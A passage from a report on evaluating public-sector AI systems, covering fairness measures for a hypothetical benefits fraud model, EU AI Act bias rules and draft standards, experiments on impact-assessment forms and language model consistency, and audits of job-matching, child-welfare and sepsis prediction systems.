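or about 4% to 16%. This range includes both group A's 5.8% and group B's 13.8%, so the office can't tell whether disabled applicants fare as well as the first group or as badly as the second. After a year of similar results, it would have 1,200 right applications and 120 false flags, and the interval would narrow to about 8% to 12%. By then, 120 disabled people would have gone through a needless investigation. An office that reports "no significant difference" after one month has mostly shown that it had too few cases.

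People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose the four combinations of sex and origin have equal numbers of correct applications and the false positive rates in the table below.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Native-born | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| All | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Immigrant women have three times the false positive rate of immigrant men, but an assessor who compared only women with men, and immigrants with native-born applicants, would find no difference. Kearns and others, cited by Grazioso and colleagues, call this "fairness gerrymandering" and would require equal rates across all combinations of characteristics.

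The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and two disability categories make 120 combinations. The office's 10,000 applications would average 83 per combination, with about four errors in each. Kearns and others therefore give small groups less weight. This makes the statistics more stable, but severe harm to a very small group then barely affects the result.

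For some people, group rates will never be informative. Two applicants with different rare disabilities may have nothing in common except that the training data contained nobody like them. Without using statistics, the office could read each false flag on such applicants individually and look for its cause. The Canadian *Spécification technique indicateur de confiance* (2026) offers non-binding guidance on statistical discrimination against people whose circumstances AI systems do not adequately take into account.

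Outcomes, like people, can be hard to group. The office might pay a claim, ask for a payslip or freeze payments. If it asks 8% of one group for payslips and freezes payments for 2%, but asks 2% of the other group for payslips and freezes payments for 8%, both groups have a flag rate of 10% when the two actions are counted together. Grazioso and colleagues warn that merging categories can hide such differences, and they propose measures that keep multiple outcomes and groups separate.

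### Testing for bias without data on ethnicity or disability

The office probably knows applicants' ages, but it may have no data on ethnicity or disability. Removing such data from the model doesn't remove bias, because other variables can act as proxies. It also leaves the office unable to check for bias.

One workaround is to guess group membership from names or postcodes. Suppose the guess is wrong for 20% of people in each group, whether or not the model flagged them. Among right applications, the false positive rate would appear to be 6.3% for group A and 9.7% for group B. The real rates are 5.8% and 13.8%, so the guesses hide more than half of the gap. This happens because group A is so much larger that slightly over half of the people assigned to group B actually belong to group A. If the guesses are more often wrong for people the model flags, the gap could instead look larger than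 it is.

Asking people is more accurate, but some will refuse, especially if the question comes from an office that might investigate them. The office would have to explain that it uses the answers to test the model and never to score anyone. Amnesty International objects to Denmark's system scoring people by foreign affiliation, which is a different use of such data.

EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin and health, among other things, but not to data on sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a extends this legal basis to deployers of high-risk systems, such as the benefits office, and to providers and deployers of other AI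 systems and models. The European Union's recitals to the amending regulation give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which can keep certain groups from getting a public service.

The processing must be strictly necessary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main safeguards:

- consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first;
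- replace names with codes, and control who has access;
- limit onward sharing;
- delete the data in good time.

In January, the EU's data protection authorities recommended a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

These limits are sensible for data that could do great damage if misused, but they make repeated testing harder. An office that deletes its ethnicity data after each test has to collect it again for the next one. The office can't use synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, to measure how often the model wrongly flags real immigrants in this city, so it would have a good case that it needs real data.

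Orrick also notes that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias. Article 10 will require providers to examine their data for bias, but Article 4a only permits the office to use sensitive data. An office that does not want to know its false positive rate for immigrants can choose not to use that data.

### The draft European standard on bias

The AI Act specifies no measure of bias and sets no limit on it, so providers will look for both in prEN 18283, a draft standard on managing bias that the Commission requested to support the act's rules on data. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a version dated November 2026. According to its summary, the draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from algorithmic factors such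 as design choices. The summary gives no specific measure of bias and no limit.

A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality of data sets, including how to measure whether they are representative, complete and correct. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC's) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that experts reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January. ETUC later proposed more guidance on mitigating bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's web page *European standards supporting the AI Act*. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could publish such standards directly after a positive vote at public enquiry, without the usual second vote (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

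The February newsletter describes the draft as covering bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. If the benefits office specified that the model should check group B more often because of its higher base rate, the office could argue that the resulting gap was intended and therefore outside the standard. DIN's summary is broader, because it says only that the draft "includes" unwanted bias. Anti-discrimination law would apply in either case.

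Much also depends on whether the final standard tells providers how to choose a measure. An existing technical report, ISO/IEC (2023), covers four: equality of opportunity (equal sensitivity), predictive equality (equal false positive rates), equalized odds (both of these) and demographic parity (equal shares flagged). The fraud model satisfies only equality of opportunity. A provider free to choose could report that result alone and leave out group B's 252 false flags.

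## Controlled experiments on assessors and on AI outputs

Whatever measure of bias or accuracy an instrument uses, somebody still has to think of the possible harms, rate them and explain them to the decision-maker. Experiments can test how well a form helps with this. Experiments on the AI system itself can test whether its answers stay the same when nothing important has changed.

### Three forms in a classroom

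For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Johnson and Heidari asked 38 students on a course about AI and society to work in teams of three or four, playing the machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative at an invented company. Each team had one 80-minute class to fill in Canada's questionnaire, a similar one from the US CIO Council, or Microsoft's form. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and half a version that interviews job applicants. Students answered the same questions about risk before and after the exercise.

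Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, with 15 students becoming more concerned and four less. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, but if each of these 19 students had independently been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because teammates influence each other.

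The students' concerns depended partly on which form they used. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who used the US form worried about children. Each form had questions on the subject its users raised. A benefits office would therefore probably learn more from a question about eligible people who stop applying than from a general one about effects on communities.

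The evidence that concern rose more with some forms than with others is much weaker. The average increase was 0.42 points with the US form and 0.08 with Canada's, but only 12 students used each form, so the total increases were five points and one point.

Students also found faults in the forms. Some who used Canada's form could not tell how their answers turned into points. One objected that its mitigation questions covered whether a procedure existed but did not specify what it should contain. Teams with the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms did not fit, because the chatbot's harms depend on what people use it for.

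Every team used a form, so an hour of talking about risk without one might have had the same effect. Johnson and Heidari measured what students believed but did not grade the completed forms.

### A short card against a full report

An assessment is of little use if the people who must act on it can't understand it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short card that sets out an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and contacts, and tested it online against a full report with similar content. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race.

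Each participant read a card about one system and a report about another. One system was a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, and the other was a car park camera that reads number plates. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two members of the research team, who did not know which document the writer had used, scored the emails from 1 to 5.

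| Group | Score, report | Score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who had the card scored higher than compliance experts who had the report. Among the public, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% of each professional group.

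However, the scoring may have favoured the card. Emails earned marks for covering the context, risks and mitigations, and the card lists risks and mitigations side by side, where a hurried writer can copy them. The team that designed the card also scored the emails. More importantly, the score did not depend on whether the recommendation was right. A card for the fraud model could list "some payments may be delayed" as its only risk and still help people write a clear, well-organised email in favour of the model.

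Some participants missed having the report's detail, and Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace reports when an organisation has to prove compliance. An office could reasonably publish both, with the card on top.

### AI help for groups that look for harms

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held 15 workshops for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. In the first five, 28 people helped design an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other ten, 54 people listed benefits, risks and mitigations, and half of the teams had the assistant. Some teams assessed a chatbot companion, and others a medical system for monitoring and allocating kidneys.

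Five raters scored each idea. They came from a pool of 90 people recruited online who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI several times a week.

For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 242 ideas and teams without it produced 163. Raters found the assisted teams' ideas more plausible and their mitigations more effective (3.67 against 3.40 out of 5), but saw little difference in originality. For the kidney system, the assisted teams' mitigations scored slightly higher and the risks they identified were more specific to the system, but most other scores were about the same. The published counts for the kidney system are 138 ideas with the assistant and 98 without it, an increase of 41%, but the figure given in the paper's text is 22%.

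An early version of the assistant posted ideas without being asked, and one participant called it "patronising". Most participants wanted to think for themselves first and turn to the AI when they ran out of ideas or time. Using it when short of time carries a risk, since one participant noticed that colleagues under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

The workshop participants also listed different risks than the AI did. They more often raised long-term risks or risks to society as a whole, while the AI mostly listed errors the model itself might make. A benefits office that relied on such an assistant would probably be warned about false flags before it was warned that residents might stop trusting the office.

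These results come from very few teams. The researchers tested three brainstorming methods for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, each with and without AI, and ran one workshop for each of the ten combinations. The chatbot comparison is therefore between three teams with AI and three without, and the kidney comparison is between two with and two without. One unusually talkative team could change the result, no matter how many ideas the raters scored.

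Chatbot teams with the assistant also felt less anxious, more confident about assessing risk, and more comfortable recommending the product (2.74 versus 1.97 out of 5), but students in the classroom had become more worried. Neither change is good or bad in itself. People who list more risks and mitigations may have good reason to feel better about a product, or they may just find a long list reassuring.

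### From better forms to fewer harms

None of these three experiments followed a real system into use, so they can't show whether better forms lead to fewer harms. A form can prevent harm only if staff notice the problem, officials act on it and their remedy works. The experiments deal mostly with noticing and explaining problems.

Even a large improvement there could have only a small effect on outcomes. Suppose a better form raises the chance that staff notice the harm from frozen payments from 40% to 70%. If officials act on half of the problems that staff notice, and half of their remedies work, the chance of preventing the harm rises from 10% to 17.5%. A trial that randomly assigned offices to the old or new form would need about 330 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only a regulator or a national government could realistically organise a trial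 that large.

### Would two assessors give the same rating?

A system's risk rating should not depend on who assesses it. No published study appears to have tested whether it does by having independent assessors complete the same impact assessment for the same system and comparing their ratings. This is a serious gap because Canada and the EU rely heavily on such ratings.

In the closest test, reported in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts for the EU risk level of two open-source systems. All five considered a hiring tool high-risk. For a medical imaging tool, which the researchers had chosen because its classification was debatable, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. The experts had already seen software classify both tools as high-risk, which probably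 increased agreement. The researchers had also selected a welfare-fraud scoring system, but dropped it because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large company use a web tool to classify AI systems under the AI Act. Each person classified their own system, so the results can't show whether assessors agree, but they do suggest why assessors might disagree. Several participants answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining how somebody could misuse their system, although it asked about intended use. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. An earlier study by Hanif and others, which Schnitzer and colleagues cite, examined whether people without legal expertise could classify systems accurately, but it used a draft of the Act.

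Researchers have measured agreement on similar tasks, with very different results. In *Farsight* (2024), raters judged how likely and how severe AI harms were. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares two assessors' scores for security controls, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) covers threats to a payment protocol for AI agents.

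| Source | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | Likelihood and severity of harms | Kappa of 0.14 and 0.09 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Mental health responses | Intraclass correlation of 0.27 |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Strength of controls, from 0 to 3 | 60% identical, 97% within one level |
| *Beyond the Mandate* | Severity of threats | 92% identical |

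These measures are not directly comparable. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. An intraclass correlation of 0.27 means that about 27% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. The 92% includes agreement by chance.

The raters who agreed most had a detailed rubric and two practice examples, and they answered narrow questions from which the researchers calculated severity. That approach should help with impact assessments too, but it won't resolve every disagreement. The mental health experts disagreed partly because they had different views on what an AI should do, and they agreed least where the stakes were highest. Averaging their ratings would hide that disagreement from the official who has to decide.

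Agreement within one level also offers limited reassurance. In the earlier Canadian example, just two mitigation points moved the fraud model from Level III to Level II. The security assessors tended to disagree about controls that were documented but not enforced, and assessors could disagree in the same way when answering Canada's mitigation questions.

Assessors may also differ because they collect different evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) reports ratings of AI agents by panels of judges, apparently language models. When a new panel used the same evidence file as the original panel, their overall levels matched in all eight cases. When a new panel used a different file, they matched in only 11 of 22.

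Canada could measure agreement between assessors with little extra work by having its peer reviewers fill in the questionnaire themselves before seeing the department's answers. Each review would then show whether two assessors reach the same level.

### Eight versions of one language model

A language model's answers can vary too, both with the wording of its instructions and from one run to the next. Yorke (2026) tested this in *Beyond accuracy* with 1,200 questions that British MPs asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o do the same in eight configurations, which differed in their instructions, examples or output format.

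Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human coders, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3% across the eight configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An office that looked only at accuracy could have picked any of them. But different configurations gave different labels to 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (24.3%). Two configurations that each get 70 out of 100 questions right can disagree on as many as 60 if they make their mistakes on different questions.

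Some of this variation did not come from the configuration. Yorke ran the standard configuration five times without changing anything, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. Pairs of these runs differed on 2.8% of labels on average, while the other configurations differed from the standard one on 5.0% to 11.6%. But the repeat runs took place about five months later, and Yorke had not fixed the exact version of the model, so part of that gap may come from changes to the model.

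Yorke then dropped every question on which the configurations disagreed, and the standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% without a single label changing. The published figures make it possible to work out what happened:

| | Questions | Matched the human label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight configurations agreed | 908 | 717 | 79.0% |
| At least one disagreed | 291 | about 118 | about 41% |
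| All questions | 1,199 | about 835 | 69.6% |

The filter removed the hard questions. That would be fine if people then dealt with those questions and the office reported how many there were, but publishing 79% as the system's accuracy would be misleading. The filter also changed the mix of topics, removing half of the questions about public lands. Even when all eight configurations agreed, they differed from the human coders on 191 questions, or 21%. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but agreement between versions of the same model doesn't show whether they were.

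A rule for sending uncertain answers to a human was just as sensitive. Yorke flagged every answer whose extracted probability score was below 0.99. This flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. Under the same written rule, an office with 10,000 documents a month would have to review either 90 or 4,100. In the configuration that flagged 0.9%, the model reasoned before it answered, and the procedure may have picked up a score from before the final answer. The result therefore shows a weakness in this way of extracting scores and doesn't mean that reasoning makes models overconfident.

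GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would change its answers or get a topic wrong. The experiment also covered only one task and one model. But the checks work for any model, and an office can't know the result for its own system until it runs them.

### What the rules say about changing answers

Yorke also analysed 37 documents that set out rules or guidance on AI in public services, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. Both sets of documents say organisations should test and monitor their systems and have people review important outputs, but leave most measures and thresholds for the organisations to choose.

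The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but doesn't specify how to measure consistency over repeated runs. Some UK guidance is more practical. A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and a testing framework for the public sector recommends looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts. None of the passages Yorke compared specifically addresses how dropping disputed cases raises accuracy.

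That omission could matter when an office tests a system against a threshold. An example threshold in the UK testing framework is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If an office instead required 80% agreement with human coders, Yorke's filter would reduce GPT-4o's shortfall from ten percentage points to one.

This analysis covers what the documents require, and public bodies may do more or less in practice. Yorke coded the documents with AI help and checked every entry, but no second person coded them independently.

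### What to ask for when the system is a language model

Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to sort 2,000 complaint letters by subject and decide what to fix first. A test on letters that staff have already sorted would show the model's accuracy. An assessment instrument should ask for three more things:

1. **Repeated runs.** The office runs the model several times on the same letters with the same settings, and reports how many labels change. Five runs are a start, but if the model gives a letter a different label one time in ten, all five runs will still agree 59% of the time. With 20 runs, that falls to 12%.
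2. **Alternative configurations.** The office tries other instructions, examples and output formats that it could reasonably have chosen. It reports how many individual labels change, as well as the accuracy of each configuration, and records the exact model version so that an update doesn't confuse the comparison.
3. **A check of the conclusion.** The office works out what it would decide under each configuration. If frozen payments are the most common complaint every time, it can act on that even if many individual labels change. If they come first in some configurations and fourth in others, staff should read a random sample of letters before deciding.

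In Yorke's experiment, the same five topics were the most common under all eight configurations, so the broad conclusion held. The more detailed conclusion that government operations was a more common topic than international affairs did not hold, because the order was reversed in three configurations.

Decisions about individual cases need a stricter standard than totals do. In 2006, an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis and women at risk of homelessness. Five configurations labelled the question as law and crime, as the human coders had, and three labelled it as social welfare. One such question hardly affects a count of topics. But if the benefits office used the label to send a letter to either the fraud team or the hardship team, the choice of configuration would determine how it treated the person concerned, even if the totals were stable.

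Yorke suggests a short record that also lists which cases the test left out, how the office chooses outputs for human review, who is responsible and what would trigger further action. No one has yet tested whether such a record improves decisions. It would at least let an outsider see that a reported accuracy of 79% was calculated without a quarter of the questions.

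## Independent audits of systems in use

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but experimenters choose the cases. An auditor of a system in use works with real cases and whatever records the organisation kept. At the hypothetical benefits office, an auditor would ask for each application's score, the case handler's ruling, the eventual payment and the results of any random checks on unflagged applications. Without those checks, the auditor would have to arrange some or leave the model's sensitivity unknown.

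The auditor also has to choose what to compare the system's results with, which could be the developer's published figures, another group of applicants, the local population, or what staff would have done without the system. A system can compare well with one of these and badly with another.

### Access and independence

Bogen (2025) distinguishes three degrees of independence in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil rights organisation. The degree depends on who controls the questions, the choice of systems and the publication of results, and on whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

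| Independence | Typical assessor | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer's own staff | Fullest, and before launch | The organisation can choose favourable tests and keep bad results to itself |
| Moderate | An outside firm under contract | Staff, documents and unreleased products, within an agreed scope | The auditor may soften findings to win future work |
| High | Journalists, academics, advocacy groups | Often only what the public can see | The assessor may miss or misread something, and usually starts after release |

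Contracts matter a lot when a company pays for an audit of its own system. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the firm ORCAA to audit one of its assessments, then let people read the report only if they accepted a legal agreement. Its competitor pymetrics paid academic researchers through a grant to their university, before they delivered any results. The researchers published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget, and pymetrics could remove proprietary information but not findings. Bogen notes that other scholars still criticised the apparent conflict of interest, but the pymetrics arrangement gives readers far more to check than HireVue's does.

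### A public employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit of the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and published the results in August.

The service has no risk score. When an employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns a ranked list of matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. The agency keeps no record of the analyst's reasons or search terms.

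The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that, on that result, the system would have passed the kind of audit New York City requires for hiring tools. But the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, so the figure for hires rests on some of the weakest data.

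She then split the shortlisting rates by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Two of these ratios fall below the four-fifths benchmark, which has no legal force in the EU. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

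The cause of the gaps is harder to identify. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. This suggests that the analysts caused the gap, though the platform's ranking may have influenced which profiles they read first. The men may also have had more relevant experience. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications, skills or work history, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Neither she nor the agency could see how TalentClue matched candidates. The platform also lets analysts filter by sex and age, but without a log of searches, nobody knows how often they did.

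Some of the more striking findings are weaker than they look. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data include no candidates of that age. Discrimination by individual analysts would rarely produce an exact zero, and Galdón-Clavell lists truncated records as one possible explanation. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates (3.51%). At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted 34, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the 285 reached an employer, but only one or two would have done so at the rate for Spanish candidates, which was about 0.5%.

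The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's rate would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's position relative to men seems to have improved, for reasons that aren't clear from the data.

### A child-welfare model in Latin America

Eticas had already audited a much larger system in 2019 and 2020, for a ministry in a Latin American country that it is not allowed to name. The international institution that funded the system had pressed for the audit, and the auditors got broad access to data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) published the main findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*.

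The model scored 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, education records and criminal records. Local childhood offices in pilot areas received lists of priority cases, with an alert suggested for children in the top 5% of scores.

Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers tried five targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the case. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases.

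The developers reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen other person. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At the alert cut-off, however, the model flagged only 73% of the children who were later separated, so a caseworker relying on it would miss about one in four.

Separation is rare, at about 3 children in 1,000. Out of 10,000 children, 30 would be separated, and the model would flag 500, including 22 of the 30, so its precision would be about 4%. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which is why it can be 0.94 when 478 of 500 flags are false. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the rarity of separation inflates the AUC. That isn't strictly true, but their practical advice to tell caseworkers the detection rate still holds.

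The auditors also found that the model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. This gap may reflect missing records rather than greater danger to citizens or unfair treatment of them. Many migrant children have no national identification number, which makes it hard to connect them to school, court or welfare records. A child with few records gives the model few signs of trouble and is also less likely to appear among the past cases it learned from.

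Missing records alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose foreign children face exactly the same risk as citizen children, but 38% of them (an invented figure) have too few records ever to reach the cut-off. Foreign children would then be flagged at 62% of the citizens' rate, so citizens would be flagged about 1.6 times as often (1 / 0.62). The audit did not measure the true risk in either group. To find out whether missing records explain the gap, someone would have to assess a random sample of foreign and citizen children without using the registries.

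Nor is it obvious which group the gap harms, because a flag here can bring both support and unwelcome attention from the state.

Other results were easier to interpret:

- Indigenous children got higher predicted risk than other children, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.
- The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers.
- A child was almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk if a relative had been through the protection agency.
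- Predicted risk rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell.
- The developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information on their parents, from training and testing. The system scored them anyway.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, built a model to warn staff of sepsis. The company developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 38,000 stays in the university's hospital system.

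Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers found 0.63. News reports, including one by Tech Brew (2021), misread this as meaning that the model was correct 63% of the time. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It also caught only 183 patients whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time, the group that alerts could have helped most.

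The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the researchers measured accuracy differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. The researchers used a clinical definition and dropped scores from after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the useful one. Epic told Tech Brew that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked "the required validation".

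A follow-up study found that Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had first tuned version 2 to its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of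 Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version 2 at three hospitals near Boston.

| Test | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 | Not given |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, Wong and colleagues | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 | Not given |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
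| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 11% at one cut-off, with the definition used in training |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues, per hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | 0.62 | 4% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model clearly outperformed version 1 at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, and this time Epic's own figures were close to what outsiders found. Most alerts are still false, though, and the AUC depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues got 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 for the same model and the same patients, depending on which of three official definitions they used.

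Tuttle and colleagues found a similar problem with the unit of analysis. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, but for patients with sepsis it counts only scores from the eight hours before onset. That ignores earlier false alarms, even though a nurse has to deal with every alert. When the researchers judged predictions hour by hour, the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

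An audit's results also depend on which cases it excludes. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases from the test. The model's sensitivity of 60% there applies only to the remaining cases, so it caught about 42% of all cases. The study's definition of sepsis also requires that doctors took cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a missed case.

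### Faults in the model and faults in its use

A provider can repair a model, but only the deployer can change how its staff use it. If an auditor reports a single error rate, without separating the model's errors from those caused by how staff use it, both will be unsure which of them has to act.

| Finding | Where the fault lies | Could a form before launch have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The child-welfare model predicts family separation | Model | Yes, by asking why the developers chose that target |
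| The system scores 16- and 17-year-olds whom the model never trained on | Use | Yes, by comparing the training group with the intended one |
| Version 1 of the sepsis model misses two thirds of cases | Model | Only with a test on the hospital's own patients |
| Muting sepsis alerts hides later, correct ones | Use | Only by replaying real alerts |
| Analysts shortlist fewer women for full-time jobs | Unclear: candidates, platform or analysts | No, it takes records of actual shortlists |

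A deployer can make a reasonable model perform badly by muting its alerts. Hospitals often silence alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, because early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who really were developing sepsis.

The cut-off score a hospital needs also varies. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic recommends starting the evaluation at 25. A hospital like Michigan that kept that setting would miss more patients than it expected, even if nothing was wrong with the software.

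Forms do better in this comparison than one might expect. The developers of the child-welfare system knew before launch about its worst decision, the choice of target, and a competent reviewer with a good questionnaire could have challenged it. No form could have supplied the Barcelona table, because there were no shortlists to count before the service started, and an agency answering in good faith would have written that trained staff review every candidate.

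### What holds outside auditors back

Auditors depend for access on organizations that may not want to be audited. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches records about the same person, but was refused access and published its method and human rights findings instead. Galdón-Clavell could not examine TalentClue's ranking even though the agency using the system cooperated. Public bodies could avoid this by making access for auditors a condition of purchase, as she recommends.

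An audit also describes only the period it covers. An audit of 2017 alone would have shown a large gender gap, and an audit of 2022 alone would have shown a small one. Regular measurement, discussed in a later section, remedies this.

Money can influence audits indirectly. The Barcelona audit was part of an EU research project whose funding conditions restricted it to bias, so nobody tested whether the service finds people suitable jobs. Eticas also has an interest of its own, because it calls for funders to require independent evaluations of the kind it carries out. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but outsiders must largely take them on trust in both of its audits. The child-welfare findings are anonymous, so no one else can check them.

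The most serious limit is that nobody has to act on an audit's findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations, and they assume that the system is still scoring children. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in a decade, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

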